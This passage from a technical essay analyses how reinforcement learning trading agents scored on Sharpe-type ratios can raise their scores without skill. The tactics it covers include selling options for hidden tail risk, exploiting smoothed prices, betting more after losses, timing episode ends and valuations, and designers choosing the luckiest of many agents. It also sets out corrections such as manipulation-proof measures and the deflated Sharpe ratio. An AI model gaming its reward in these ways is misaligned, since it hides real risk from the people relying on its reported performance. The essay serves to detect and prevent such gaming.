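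They also work out a more realistic case, in which the logarithm of the index is normally distributed, with a volatility of 15% a year and an expected return 10 percentage points above cash. The index alone has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.631, and selling options can raise it without any skill at forecasting. Selling 0.84 calls for each unit of the index, with a strike about 1% above its starting level, raises the ratio to 0.731. Selling 2.58 puts with a strike 12% below the starting level and 0.77 calls with a strike 12% above it raises the ratio to 0.743, close to the maximum of 0.748. The portfolio that reaches the maximum has limited gains and a long tail of losses.

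The improvement shrinks as the trader records returns more often. In the same case, the maximum ratio is 18.6% above the index's own with yearly returns and 1.4% above it with monthly returns. The same formulas give less than 0.1% with daily returns. In a simulator that generates prices from this model and prices options to match, an agent rewarded with a daily Sharpe ratio would have almost no reason to sell options.

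Selling options at market prices has sometimes earned far more than the model suggests. In *The Dynamics of the Hedge Fund Industry*, Lo (2005) uses market prices from 1992 to 1999 to calculate the results of a hypothetical fund called Capital Decimation Partners. Each month the fund sells as many S&P 500 puts as its collateral allows, with strikes about 7% below the index. Its yearly Sharpe ratio is 1.94, compared with 0.98 for the index, and it loses money in 6 of 96 months, compared with 36 for the index.

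Until July 1998, the fund's largest drawdown was 2.8% and its Calmar ratio was about 16. It then lost 18.3% and 16.2% in successive months, which cut its Calmar ratio to about 1.2. It still gained 87% in 1998. Even with these losses, the eight-year record probably understates the risk, because it includes no crash like that of October 1987.

In 1998, Integral Investment Management, a Dallas fund, claimed to have the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry. According to a *Wall Street Journal* account that Goetzmann and colleagues cite, its manager promised 1 to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, with losses only if the relevant stocks fell by more than 30%. The fund appears to have sold puts on American stock indices as part of its strategy. The Art Institute of Chicago, one of its investors, lost nearly $43 million.

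### Selling insurance with ordinary trades

An agent that can trade only shares and cash can produce much the same pattern of returns as one that sells options. Lo describes a second imaginary fund that buys more of a stock as its price falls and sells as it rises, borrowing when necessary. These trades copy the returns from selling a two-year put with a strike of $25 on a stock that starts at $40. Anyone looking at the list of trades would see only a habit of buying after the price falls.

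Suppose an agent buys one share each time the price drops by $1 and sells it when the price recovers by $1. Each dip that reverses earns $1. But if the price falls from $100 to $80 without a rebound, the agent holds 20 shares at a loss of $190, equal to the profit from 190 dips. If every dip in the training prices soon reversed, this policy would score very well on all three ratios and on raw profit.

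This differs from changing positions in response to the account's own past gains or losses, although the two can look similar when the agent holds only one asset.

### Smoothed prices

Suppose an account reports the average of this month's return and last month's. The mean stays the same over a long record. If the true returns are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the reported variance is

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^2\sigma^2 + \left(\tfrac12\right)^2\sigma^2 = \tfrac12\sigma^2,$$

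so the standard deviation falls by 29% and the Sharpe ratio rises by 41%. If the account spreads each return over three months, with weights of 50, 30 and 20%, the ratio rises by 62%.

The effect can be even larger in a short record. The opening six-month example had returns of +4, −2, +3, −1, +6 and +2%. If the month before them earned 2%, averaging each month with the previous one gives +3, +1, +0.5, +1, +2.5 and +4%. The mean is still 2%, but the Sharpe ratio rises from 0.66 to 1.45. Both losing months disappear, so the Sortino and Calmar ratios become infinite. A long decline would still lower the Calmar ratio, however, because two-month smoothing leaves most of the fall in the record, only a little later.

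Returns can be smoothed without anyone falsifying prices. When an asset rarely trades, its owner may value it at the last known price or at an estimate close to it. Changes in its real value then appear in the accounts gradually, which makes successive returns correlated. Getmansky, Lo and Makarov (2004), whose work Lo summarises, argue that illiquid assets and smoothed returns are the likely cause of the strong month-to-month correlation they found in some hedge funds' returns.

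The correlation between successive reported returns, which is 0.5 in the two-month example, can also be used to correct the ratio. Multiplying the monthly Sharpe ratio by $\sqrt{12}$ ignores this correlation and makes the yearly ratio 38% too high. When the correlation is included, the variance of the smoothed account's yearly return is 11.5 times the variance of a true monthly return, compared with 12 times without smoothing, so its yearly ratio is only 2% above the true one. Lo's 2002 paper derives the general correction and finds that it can change the ranking of hedge funds dramatically.

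The simplest way to correct a reward for smoothed prices is to compute the ratio from returns over periods much longer than the delay in prices. But longer periods increase how much an agent can gain by selling options, as the difference between 1.4% and 18.6% shows. A designer whose agent can trade both options and illiquid assets therefore can't solve both problems by changing the length of the period.

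### What would let an agent learn this

An agent can learn to earn small, steady gains at the risk of rare, large losses if its actions include selling options or adding to a position as the price falls. It is most likely to do so when its training data contain few crashes. Chen (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, notes that most option-hedging agents train in model-generated markets that leave out the crashes in real data. Chen trained an agent on historical data to reduce its worst losses and tested it on 2018–2023. Its average loss in the worst cases was 3.1% smaller than with a standard hedging rule, and it also did better than versions trained in simulated markets. This result comes from a single test period, but it suggests that training data can change how an agent handles rare losses.

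Simulators can also make risky positions look safer if they leave out collateral requirements. During a crash, a real broker may force an option seller to close positions that a simulated account could hold until prices recover.

An agent can benefit from smoothing without understanding it, as long as it can choose between assets. If two assets have the same true returns but the simulator updates the price of one slowly, a Sharpe reward will favour that asset because its returns look smoother. If the simulator also lets the agent trade at the old price, the agent can earn fictitious profits by buying after good news that the price does not yet reflect.

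An agent that controls when its positions are valued could raise its ratio in a similar way. If the reward counts only profits and losses on closed positions, the agent can close its winners and keep its losers open until they recover or the episode ends. Some designs delay rewards deliberately. *A Risk Sensitive Contract-unified Reinforcement Learning Approach for Option Hedging* (2024) tests a reward that is zero until the option expires. This can work because the method measures the risk of the final result. A Sharpe ratio computed from such rewards would leave out any loss that reversed before expiry. The index and currency traders described earlier had fewer opportunities to hide losses this way, because their programs revalued widely traded assets at every step.

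A brief search found no experiment in which a trading agent learned to raise its ratio by either method, so this remains a prediction from finance theory, though related work makes it plausible. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) finds that agents can discover sequences of trades that profit from their own effect on prices, although those agents were pursuing profit, not hiding risk. Researchers also train agents on sold options. *MLP-Initialized Reinforcement Learning for Exit Timing in SPX Short-Straddle Portfolios* (2026) studies when to close positions made up of a sold put and a sold call, and warns that its results do not show that the policies eliminate the risk of extreme losses.

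### A measure that resists manipulation

Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, written with Goetzmann and Spiegel, found that gaming can greatly raise popular measures even when trading costs are high. They proposed a replacement. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, gives its formula, which in the notation used here is

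$$\Theta = \frac{1}{(1-\rho)\,\Delta t}\,\ln\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\frac{1+R_t}{1+r^f_t}\right]^{1-\rho}\right).$$

Here $R_t$ is the account's full return, including interest, $\Delta t$ is the length of a step in years, and $\rho$ is how strongly the investor dislikes risk, usually from 2 to 4. A score of 3% means that the account was as good as a riskless investment paying 3 percentage points a year more than cash, with continuous compounding.

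A manipulation-proof measure should not let traders with no special information raise their expected score by moving away from a benchmark such as a market index, but it should let traders with real information do so. Rácz lists the properties that achieve this. A higher return always raises the score, so traders have no reason to give up large gains. Each further loss lowers the score more than the last, so a rare crash lowers it more than the crash's average size suggests. The contribution of one step does not depend on the others, so earlier results do not change how the measure values the next return. The power function makes the measure consistent with standard theories of how markets price risk.

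In the three-outcome example, with $\rho = 3$, the index scores 1.80% and the option seller 1.62%, the reverse of their order under the Sharpe ratio. The index also scores higher at $\rho = 2$ and $\rho = 4$. The strategy that earns 1% a month and occasionally loses 50% scores −6.3% a year at $\rho = 3$ when crashes occur at their true frequency, so it ranks below cash. At a tenth of the size, it scores +0.5%. The measure therefore gives an agent a reason to choose a sensible position size, which a ratio does not.

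It works well as a per-step reward. When $\rho$ is above 1, ranking records of equal length by $\Theta$ is the same as ranking them by the sum of

$$g_t = \frac{1}{1-\rho}\left(\left[\frac{1+R_t}{1+r^f_t}\right]^{1-\rho}-1\right).$$

The program needs no window or running averages, and it gives holding cash a reward of zero. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the reward becomes the log return in excess of cash. At $\rho = 3$, a 1% gain gives a reward of 0.00985 and a 50% loss gives −1.5, so one crash cancels the reward from 152 good months. It cancels about 70 good months with the log return and 50 with the simple return. Since the crash comes after 99 good months on average, only the reward with $\rho = 3$ discourages running the strategy at full size.

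The measure can't account for a crash that never happens in training, however. A record of the same strategy without a crash scores +11.9% a year. Smoothed prices can also raise the score. Rácz writes that smoothing cannot improve it, but the approximation he gives,

$$\Theta \approx \frac{1}{\Delta t}\left[\bar x + \frac{1-\rho}{2}\,s^2\right],$$

rises when the variance $s^2$ falls and the average excess return $\bar x$ stays the same, if $\rho$ is above 1. For an account with a volatility of 15% a year and a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.5, the approximation gives a score of 5.25% at $\rho = 3$, and two-month smoothing raises it to about 6.4%. Accurate prices and training data with realistic crashes are therefore still necessary.

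Designers can also use the measure to check a trained agent. The doubt ratio, which Rácz takes from Brown and colleagues (2010), compares the scores at two levels of $\rho$ and is roughly $2\bar x/s^2 + 1$. It estimates how cautious an investor would have to be to take so small a position in a strategy with that record. Brown and colleagues found 34 hedge funds with ratios above 150, about 2% of their sample, and other statistical tests also flagged 80% of those 34 as suspicious. The strategy with steady gains has a doubt ratio of about 800 before its first crash, while an index that beats cash by 8% a year with a volatility of 16% has a ratio of about 7. But the ratio also rises when an honest trader takes smaller positions. Holding a tenth as much of the same index raises it to about 64, so a designer should adjust agents to the same volatility before comparing them.

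## Taking more risk after losses and less after gains

An agent scored on its Sharpe ratio over a whole year can raise the ratio by sizing its later bets according to how the earlier ones turned out. This works because scaling only the later bets affects the ratio, although multiplying every position by the same number would not. After a lucky start, ordinary returns would lower the ratio, so the agent does better to trade small. After a poor start, it does better to trade large, because small positions would only preserve the bad record.

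### Two bets with the same odds

Suppose two traders each have an account of 100 and can bet on a stock in two successive quarters. In each quarter the stock rises 10% with probability 60% and falls 10% with probability 40%, whatever happened before. Cash earns nothing and trading is free. The score is the average total profit divided by the standard deviation of total profit across the possible outcomes. The steady trader holds 100 of stock in both quarters. The adjusting trader also starts with 100 of stock, then holds 80 after a gain and 120 after a loss.

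| Stock | Probability | Steady trader's profit | Adjusting trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, up | 36% | +20 | +18 |
| Up, down | 24% | 0 | +2 |
| Down, up | 24% | 0 | +2 |
| Down, down | 16% | −20 | −22 |
| Mean | | 4.00 | 3.92 |
| Standard deviation | | 13.86 | 13.44 |
| Sharpe ratio | | 0.289 | 0.292 |

The adjustment lowers the average profit by 2% and the standard deviation by 3%, so the ratio rises slightly, and no other strategy has a higher one. The adjusting trader holds a position equal to twice the gap between its account and a target of 150. The gap is 50 at the start, 40 after a gain and 60 after a loss. Any other target above 100 gives the same ratio, because it multiplies every position by the same factor.

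The account can never exceed its target, but the trader bets more after losses, so the worst outcome is worse than the steady trader's. Ordinary trades then produce the same pattern of limited gains and large losses as selling options.

### A plan the trader would not choose again

After the first quarter, a trader who considers only the remaining quarter has no reason to prefer 80 or 120, because every position size gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.204 for that quarter. The best size for the whole period, however, depends on the first quarter's result.

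The conflict is sharper if the trader maximises average profit minus a fixed multiple of its variance. For one value of that multiple, the best plan at the start is still to hold 100 in the first quarter, then 80 after a gain or 120 after a loss. But if the trader solves the problem again after the first quarter with the same multiple, the best position is 96 after either result. Economists call such a goal time-inconsistent.

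This matters for reinforcement learning because Q-learning and many related methods rely on dynamic programming, which assumes that the best way to continue from a situation does not depend on how the agent got there. Ma and colleagues say that this assumption fails for variance, which is one of two reasons they give for why the Sharpe ratio is hard to optimise. In their setting, the agent trades forever, and they prove that at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state. With a fixed scoring period, the agent also needs to know its returns so far and the time left. If it observes only prices and usually holds a long position, a fall in the price can be a rough sign that it has lost money.

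### Many periods and longer horizons

In *Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings* (working paper 2007, journal article 2008), Cvitanić, Lazrak and Wang solve the problem for a fund manager who trades continuously. They assume that trading is free, the interest rate is constant, nobody adds or withdraws money, and the market is complete, meaning that the manager can trade every source of risk. The manager chooses a target average return and minimises the variance of the account's final value.

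For one stock with a constant expected return $\mu$ and volatility $\sigma$, the best amount to hold is

$$\frac{\mu-r^f}{\sigma^2}\left(H e^{r^f t} - X_t\right),$$

where $X_t$ is the account's value and $H$ depends on the return the manager aims for and the horizon. This is the earlier rule with a target that grows at the interest rate. With an expected return of 10%, a volatility of 20% and interest of 3%, the manager holds 1.75 times the gap.

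Their four-quarter example uses the same stock as the table above and aims for 2% a quarter. The manager starts with 109% of the account in the stock, borrowing the extra 9%. The stock position falls to 79% of the account after one good quarter, and rises to 147% after one bad quarter and 314% after three bad ones. A fourth bad quarter would leave the account down 59%, compared with 37% for a manager who kept 109% in the stock throughout.

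In a complete market, the variance of the remaining return falls after good results and rises after bad ones, even if expected returns and volatilities change over time. The amount held in the stock may not follow this pattern, because when expected returns vary, a more attractive market is a separate reason to hold more. In some calculations with a short horizon and a stock expected to earn less than cash, the best strategy was to buy after good returns.

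Cvitanić and colleagues then consider a manager who maximises the ratio one quarter at a time for an investor who cares about a longer period. With the same stock and a 10% target return, the manager achieves a ratio of 0.341 over one year, when 0.361 was attainable, and 0.641 over five years, when 0.919 was attainable. For average returns of 6 to 14%, the best five-year ratio is between 26 and 68% higher than the quarterly manager's. An agent trained on three-month episodes and then left to trade for years is in the same position as this manager.

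This disadvantage is real only for an investor who wants a high five-year Sharpe ratio for its own sake. By their formulas, holding the stock has a Sharpe ratio of 0.63 over five years and 0.58 over thirty, while the best attainable ratio grows from 0.92 to 6.20. Holding the stock scores badly mainly because compounding spreads out the good outcomes, and that spread counts as risk in the ratio. They note that an investor with constant relative risk aversion, a common type of risk preference, would keep a constant share of the account in the stock when the odds don't change.

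The gap is much wider when expected returns vary and tend to revert to their average. In one comparison, the best one-year ratio is 127% above the quarterly manager's, compared with 7.5% when expected returns are constant. Part of the difference comes from the problem's setup, which requires the quarterly manager to aim for the same return every quarter, even when the market offers almost nothing above cash and reaching that target takes enormous positions.

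They also simulated 3,000 funds that maximise a one-year ratio. Depending on the target return, 59 to 67% of the funds with below-median returns in the first half of the year then increased their volatility by more than the median fund did. Brown, Harlow and Starks had found that about 55% of such real funds did so from 1980 to 1991, where chance would give 50%. Real managers may have another motive, since investors move money to the year's winners, and some later researchers dispute the finding. The simulated funds also follow a strategy that was calculated rather than learned, so they show what the ratio rewards but not whether a learning agent would discover it.

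Goetzmann and colleagues reach a similar result for a ratio computed from recorded returns. If the average excess return so far is negative, more borrowing always raises the expected ratio, although moderate borrowing gives most of the benefit. If the average is positive, one position size maximizes the expected ratio. For example, suppose volatility so far is 15% and the best attainable ratio is 0.6. A manager whose excess return has averaged 2% should aim for an average of 30% from then on, while one who has averaged 14% should aim for 8%.

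### When the differential Sharpe ratio rewards variance

The differential Sharpe ratio contains the same incentive at every step. If the next return has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the expected reward is

$$E[D] = \frac{B\,(m-A)-\tfrac12 A\,(m^2+v-B)}{(B-A^2)^{3/2}},$$

and it changes with the variance at the rate

$$\frac{\partial E[D]}{\partial v} = -\frac{A}{2\,(B-A^2)^{3/2}}.$$

Saffell interprets the second term of the reward as a penalty for increased risk, but it penalizes risk only while the running average $A$ is positive. If the running standard deviation is 1%, doubling the variance of the next return lowers the expected reward by 0.025 when $A$ is 0.05% and raises it by the same amount when $A$ is −0.05%.

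The Sharpe ratio itself rises with volatility when returns are negative. A fund that loses 5% with 10% volatility has a ratio of −0.5, while one that loses 5% with 20% volatility has a higher ratio, −0.25.

The next table shows the expected reward for the daily trader from the earlier examples. Its strategy earns an average of 0.05% a day at normal size, with a standard deviation of 1%, but luck has pushed its running average up or down. The running standard deviation is 1% in every row.

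| Running average A | Cash | Normal size | Three times normal | Best size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.15% | −0.077 | −0.101 | −0.600 | 0.34 |
| +0.05% | −0.025 | 0.000 | −0.100 | 1 |
| +0.01% | −0.005 | 0.040 | 0.100 | 5 |
| −0.05% | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.401 | no limit |

When $A$ is positive, the best size is roughly the strategy's true average return divided by $A$. This is algebraically equivalent to the rule of Goetzmann and colleagues, with the running averages in place of the record. When bad luck has made $A$ negative, the reward always favours a larger position.

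The expected differential reward has no limit because it only approximates the change in the ratio. If the running ratio is −0.05 and the agent bets an enormous sum on a fair coin toss, the exact ratio moves to about +0.10 or −0.10. These average to zero, so the expected gain is only 0.05, while the expected differential reward grows with the square of the stake.

### Larger bets or cash?

A negative $A$ also produces the reward for holding cash described earlier, which even a losing strategy can beat. If the agent can change the size of its bets, trading has a higher expected reward than cash when

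$$\frac{m}{m^2+v} > \frac{A}{2B}.$$

When $A$ is positive, only a strategy with a positive average return can pass this test. When $A$ is negative, more variance makes the test easier for a losing strategy to pass. For example, if the running average is −0.10% and the running standard deviation is 1%, a strategy whose own standard deviation is 1% beats cash as long as its average loss is below 0.05% a day. That limit rises to 0.20% a day for a strategy with a standard deviation of 2%, and to 0.46% for one with 3%.

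The random trader from the discussion of inactive agents had a running ratio that settled near −0.11. At that ratio, its expected reward is 0.056 in cash, zero at normal size, 0.056 at double size and 0.223 at triple size. Because the reward is lowest at normal size and rises in both directions, a program that follows the slope of the immediate reward could end up in cash or at its position limit, depending on which way it first moves.

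An agent that gives more weight to future rewards has more reason to move to cash. If the random trader permanently triples its positions, its running ratio improves from −0.110 to −0.095 over about 29 days, ignoring random fluctuations. The ratio then falls back to −0.110 as the averages adjust to the larger bets, so the agent would have to keep increasing its bets to keep getting the extra reward. In cash, the ratio rises almost to zero. With a discount rate of 0.9, the total reward is about 1 for tripling and about 0.5 for cash. Raising the discount rate to 0.99 leaves the total for tripling at about 1 but increases the total for cash to about 3.7.

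### Defences

The simplest repair is to put a floor under $A$ in the term that contains the squared return. The floor has to be well above zero, because a floor of zero removes the reward for variance without adding a penalty, and an agent that expects any profit will still bet as much as it can. For the daily trader, a floor of 0.025% limits the best position size to about twice normal. The agent will still cut its positions after a lucky run, and with the floor the rewards no longer add up to the change in the Sharpe ratio.

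Holding both $A$ and $B$ constant removes the dependence on past results. Apart from constants, the reward becomes the return minus a fixed multiple of the squared return, about 2.5 for the daily trader when returns are written as fractions. The best position size then stays the same as long as the odds do. The program has to apply this penalty at every step, because a penalty on the variance of the total profit brings back the plan of holding 80 after a gain and 120 after a loss. The manipulation-proof measure of Ingersoll and Welch also avoids the problem, because it reflects the kind of preference for which a constant share is best.

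A position limit does not prevent a trader from taking more risk after losses. If the trader in the two-quarter example can hold at most 100, it can still achieve a ratio of 0.292 by starting with 83, then holding 67 after a gain and 100 after a loss. With the differential Sharpe ratio, a limit stops a losing agent from increasing its bets forever, but it also gives the agent a reason to stay at the limit while it is losing.

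Saffell's single-asset traders hold positions of a fixed size, so they could not have learned to bet more after losses and less after gains. If an agent can choose its position size, a designer can test for this behaviour with a method borrowed from Brown, Harlow and Starks. The designer divides the test data into years, computes the volatility of the agent's returns in each half, and checks whether it rises more after a poor first half than after a good one. Market volatility often rises after prices fall, so the designer should also compare the agent's position sizes. The test should then be repeated on artificial prices whose odds never change, because a profit-seeking trader would have no reason to react to its own record there.

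## Short windows and repeated trials: ratios raised by chance

A measured Sharpe ratio is an estimate, and over a short record it can reflect luck more than skill. Luck affects a reinforcement learning trader during training, when each reward may be computed from only a few returns, and again afterwards, when the designer keeps the best of many trained agents.

### How far a measured ratio strays from the true one

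In 2002, Lo worked out the size of the error. If $S$ is the true ratio per step and $T$ the number of returns, and the returns are independent and normally distributed, the standard error of the measured ratio is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\tfrac12 S^2}{T}}.$$

The 1 comes from the error in the average return, and the $\tfrac12 S^2$ from the error in the standard deviation. For the daily trader of the earlier examples, with $S = 0.05$, the second term is 0.00125, so the error in the daily ratio is very close to $1/\sqrt{T}$. The error in the yearly ratio is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of years.

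Real returns are rarely normal. Deng, Dulaney and McCann (2012), in *Sharpe Ratio Practice Note*, give a version of the formula with two more terms in the numerator:

$$1+\tfrac12 S^2 - \gamma_3 S + \tfrac{\gamma_4-3}{4}S^2.$$

The skewness $\gamma_3$ is negative when large losses are more common than large gains. The kurtosis $\gamma_4$ is 3 for normal returns and higher when extreme returns are more common. For a trader with a monthly ratio of $S = 0.5$, a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 15, roughly the profile of an option seller, the ratio's standard error is 73% larger than the formula for normal returns gives. For a daily ratio of $S = 0.05$ with the same skewness and kurtosis, it is only 8% larger, because both extra terms shrink with $S$.

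Correlation between successive returns affects the error in the average return at any time scale. If each return has a correlation of 0.2 with the one before, and the correlation fades geometrically after that, the standard error is about 22% larger than for uncorrelated returns. Volatility also comes in clusters. López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails*, derive a standard error for a common model of such clusters. They also show that the usual square-root rule holds only if averages of squared returns converge at the square-root rate too, and with sufficiently heavy tails they converge more slowly.

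### A reward that is mostly noise

The table applies the simple formula to a windowed ratio reward for the same daily trader, whose true yearly ratio is about 0.8. The last column compares this trader with a second one who has no skill and whose returns are independent of the first trader's.

| Window | Standard error (per day) | Standard error (per year) | Rewards below zero | Chance that the unskilled trader scores higher |
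|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 0.22 | 3.55 | 41% | 44% |
| 100 days | 0.10 | 1.59 | 31% | 36% |
| 252 days | 0.06 | 1.00 | 21% | 29% |

With a 20-day window, the noise is more than four times the size of the true ratio, and the reward ranks the two traders correctly only slightly more often than chance. Even with a full year of returns, it ranks them wrongly more than a quarter of the time.

Training averages out some of this noise, but more slowly than it would if every reward came from separate days. A year of trading contains 233 full 20-day windows, of which at most 12 can be chosen without overlap. Replaying the same prices adds no new data, so with ten years of daily prices, the measured yearly ratio of any fixed policy has a standard error of about 0.32, however often the agent sees them.

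### How an agent can profit from the window

With a 20-day window, most returns count toward 20 rewards, but returns near the end of an episode count toward fewer. If a trade incurs a cost 15 days before the final day and earns its profit on the final day, the cost counts toward 16 rewards and the profit toward one. Late in an episode, the agent therefore has an incentive to avoid trades that take time to profit and to prefer trades that gain first and lose later.

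An old loss leaving the window can change the reward more than today's trade does. Suppose the window holds one loss of 5% and 19 returns with an average of 0.1% and a standard deviation of 1%. The ratio is −0.103 per day. The next day the loss leaves the window, and if the agent held cash that day, the ratio rises to 0.098. If the agent had instead gained 1%, the ratio would have reached 0.146. The loss leaving the window raised the ratio by about 0.20, four times the 0.05 that the gain would have added. An algorithm that gives credit to recent actions will reinforce whatever the agent did just before the jump.

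A designer might instead reward the change in the windowed ratio. Without discounting, these changes add up to the last window's ratio minus the first window's, so only the last 20 returns of the episode matter for most of the agent's decisions.

An agent that can end its own episodes can raise its expected reward without skill by choosing when to stop. Suppose an agent trades at random and receives a single reward when it ends the episode, the Sharpe ratio so far. It trades for 20 days, stops if it is ahead, and otherwise continues to day 252. Half of its episodes end on day 20, with an average annualized ratio of about 2.8. The rest end with an average of about −0.2, because 232 more days of trading dilute the early loss. The agent's expected annualized ratio is therefore 1.3.

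Fixed-length episodes remove most of this advantage. If the program fills the remaining days with zero returns, the same rule earns an expected ratio of 0.29. The incentive to stop after an early win remains, and it also explains the earlier lucky-trade example.

Simulators that end an episode when the account falls below a limit let the agent exploit the reward in a different way. A large loss can keep rewards negative for as long as it stays in the window, and an agent near the limit can avoid the remaining negative rewards by losing a little more, which ends the episode.

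### The best of many agents

Suppose a designer trains 100 agents, none of which has any skill, and tests them all on the same year. If their results are independent, each yearly ratio is a random draw with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of $N$ such draws has an expected value of approximately

$$K(N) = (1-c)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1N\right) + c\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right),$$

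where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$, $e$ is about 2.718 and $c$ is about 0.577. For 100 agents the two normal values are 2.33 and 2.68, so the best agent has an expected yearly ratio of 2.53. Longer tests reduce it:

| Agents without skill | 1 year | 5 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.51 |
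| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 0.65 |

Testing ten times as many agents raises the expected best ratio by less than 1, so a researcher may not notice the inflation growing.

*Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (Pav, 2026) simulated searches among strategies that did differ in skill. Each search tested between 10 and 2,500 strategies on six months to eight years of daily returns and kept the one with the highest measured Sharpe ratio. Across 60,000 simulations, the winner's measured ratio had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with its true ratio. The James-Stein estimate, which pulls the winner's measured ratio towards the average of all the strategies, had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the true ratio.

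The amount of pull depends on how much the measured ratios vary beyond what noise alone would produce. With $k$ strategies, measured ratios $\hat S_i$ and noise variance $v$, the estimate keeps this fraction of the winner's lead over the average:

$$1-\frac{(k-2)\,v}{\sum_i(\hat S_i-\bar S)^2}.$$

If 100 agents tested for a year have an average ratio of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1.25, the fraction of the variance not due to noise is 0.37. The estimated true ratio of a winner that measured 3.0 is then about 1.2. If the standard deviation is only 1, almost all of the variance is noise and the estimate is close to 0.1.

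This works less well when the strategies' returns are highly correlated, as they may be for agents trained on the same prices. Luck then moves the agents' ratios together and doesn't change their order. For correlations above 0.75, Pav found that the raw ratio ranked winners better than the James-Stein estimate did. However, the shared luck still affects the winner's ratio, and a good year for the whole group can make every agent in it look skilled.

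### Where the trials come from

A reinforcement learning project can run through hundreds of trials without anyone deciding to search for a good result. The random seed, which sets the agent's starting weights and its exploration, is enough to change the result completely. *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* (2026) used PPO to search for trading signals, running it on three seeds with the same settings and test period. The Sharpe ratio was +1.33 for one seed and −3.06 for another, and the average across all three was −0.76.

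The same problem occurs outside finance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes work by Agarwal and colleagues on Atari games. When researchers compared algorithms by average scores over five runs per game, a change with no real effect appeared to help in more than half of the comparisons.

Testing several hyperparameter settings, such as learning rates and network sizes, and saving several checkpoints for each multiplies the number of trials. *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) describes a trader whose designers tried 180 configurations for each of eight pairings of algorithm and asset. They trained each configuration for up to 2,000 episodes and checked it on validation data every 50 episodes, which allows up to 40 checkpoints per configuration and 57,600 in all. The validation period lasted about 20 months. If 180 configurations had no skill and independent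 results, the best would have an expected yearly ratio of about 2.1 over that period, before any choice among checkpoints. The designers then tested the chosen agents on later data, which is the right safeguard because the winning validation ratio is weak evidence of future performance.

Tuning reward weights also adds trials, because every value of a drawdown penalty or an adaptation rate that a designer tries and rejects counts as one, even if tried by hand. Choosing a performance measure after seeing the results is a trial too. In *PPO-HRAP* (2026), for example, which reran its traders on five seeds, the proposed method had the highest average profit, but an agent trained with SAC, another standard algorithm, had better average Sharpe and Calmar ratios. Reporting the average over all seeds avoids the selection involved in reporting only the best one.

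### The deflated Sharpe ratio

David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado published the deflated Sharpe ratio in 2014 as a correction for this kind of search. It tests whether the winner's ratio is higher than would be expected from luck.

First, the researcher counts the trials, $N$, and computes the variance $V$ of their Sharpe ratios. The threshold is then

$$S_0 = \sqrt{V}\,K(N),$$

the expected best ratio if no trial had any skill. Finally, the test compares the winner's ratio $\hat S$ with the threshold, allowing for the length of the record and the shape of the returns:

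$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(\hat S - S_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma_3\hat S+\frac{\gamma_4-1}{4}\hat S^2}}\right).$$

The test uses ratios per step, which here is one day. Suppose the best of 100 agents has a yearly ratio of 3.0 over 252 days, with a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 8, and the standard deviation of the 100 yearly ratios is 1. The winner's daily ratio is then 0.189 and the threshold is 0.159. The test gives 66%, well below the usual 95%. Ignoring the other 99 agents and setting the threshold to zero would have given 99.6%. The winner would have needed a yearly ratio of about 4.5 to pass.

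The 66% is not the probability that the agent has skill, which also depends on how common skill is among agents of this kind. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists confusing the two among five common errors in using the ratio.

The test needs accurate inputs. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) takes $N$ and $V$ from a ledger in which the program records every strategy that the search evaluates, instead of relying on a researcher's memory. The program should also record the full returns. *VST* (2026) compares 852 candidate portfolios with the luck threshold and finds that 47 exceed it, but its records held only summary ratios, so it could not correct for skewness and kurtosis. The threshold also assumes that trials without skill have an average ratio of zero, so portfolios that all own stocks in a rising market may exceed it without skill.

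Trials are hard to count when they resemble each other. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, studied searches in which a large language model proposed trading rules, tested them and revised them about 100 times. By one measure, 100 trials amounted to 6 to 8 independent ones. The Kish formula, which uses the average correlation between trials, gives typical values of 14 to 32 for searches of that length. With $V$ unchanged, using 7 trials instead of 100 lowers the threshold from 2.53 standard deviations to 1.39. Using the full count is therefore more cautious, although similar trials also reduce $V$, which lowers the threshold.

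### The probability of backtest overfitting

A backtest is a simulation on past prices. The probability of backtest overfitting, due to Bailey and colleagues, measures whether the trial that looks best in one part of a backtest also does well in the rest. It needs no formula for the distribution of returns:

1. Put the returns of all $H$ trials in a table, with one column per trial and one row per time step.
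2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, such as 14.
3. Choose half of the blocks as the selection set, and use the rest as the test set. With 14 blocks there are 3,432 ways to do this.
4. For each choice, find the trial with the best performance in the selection set and its rank in the test set, counting from the worst.
5. Divide the rank by $H+1$. The probability of overfitting is the share of choices for which the result is below one half.

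If the best of 50 trials in the selection set ranks twelfth from the bottom in the test set, its relative rank is 12/51, or 0.24, and that choice counts as overfitting. When all the trials are equally good, the probability of overfitting should be about 50%, because the selected trial's rank in the test set is random.

### Overfitting tests on trading agents

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading*, Gort, Liu and colleagues (2022) applied this test to agents trading ten cryptocurrencies at five-minute intervals. The reward was the change in account value after a trading cost of 0.3%. Using data from February to April 2022, they tried 50 of 2,700 hyperparameter combinations for each of three algorithms, PPO, TD3 and SAC. They chose the settings by average performance over ten training and validation splits. For comparison, they also chose PPO settings with a single validation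 period and with ordinary five-fold cross-validation. An agent passed if its probability of overfitting was below 10%.

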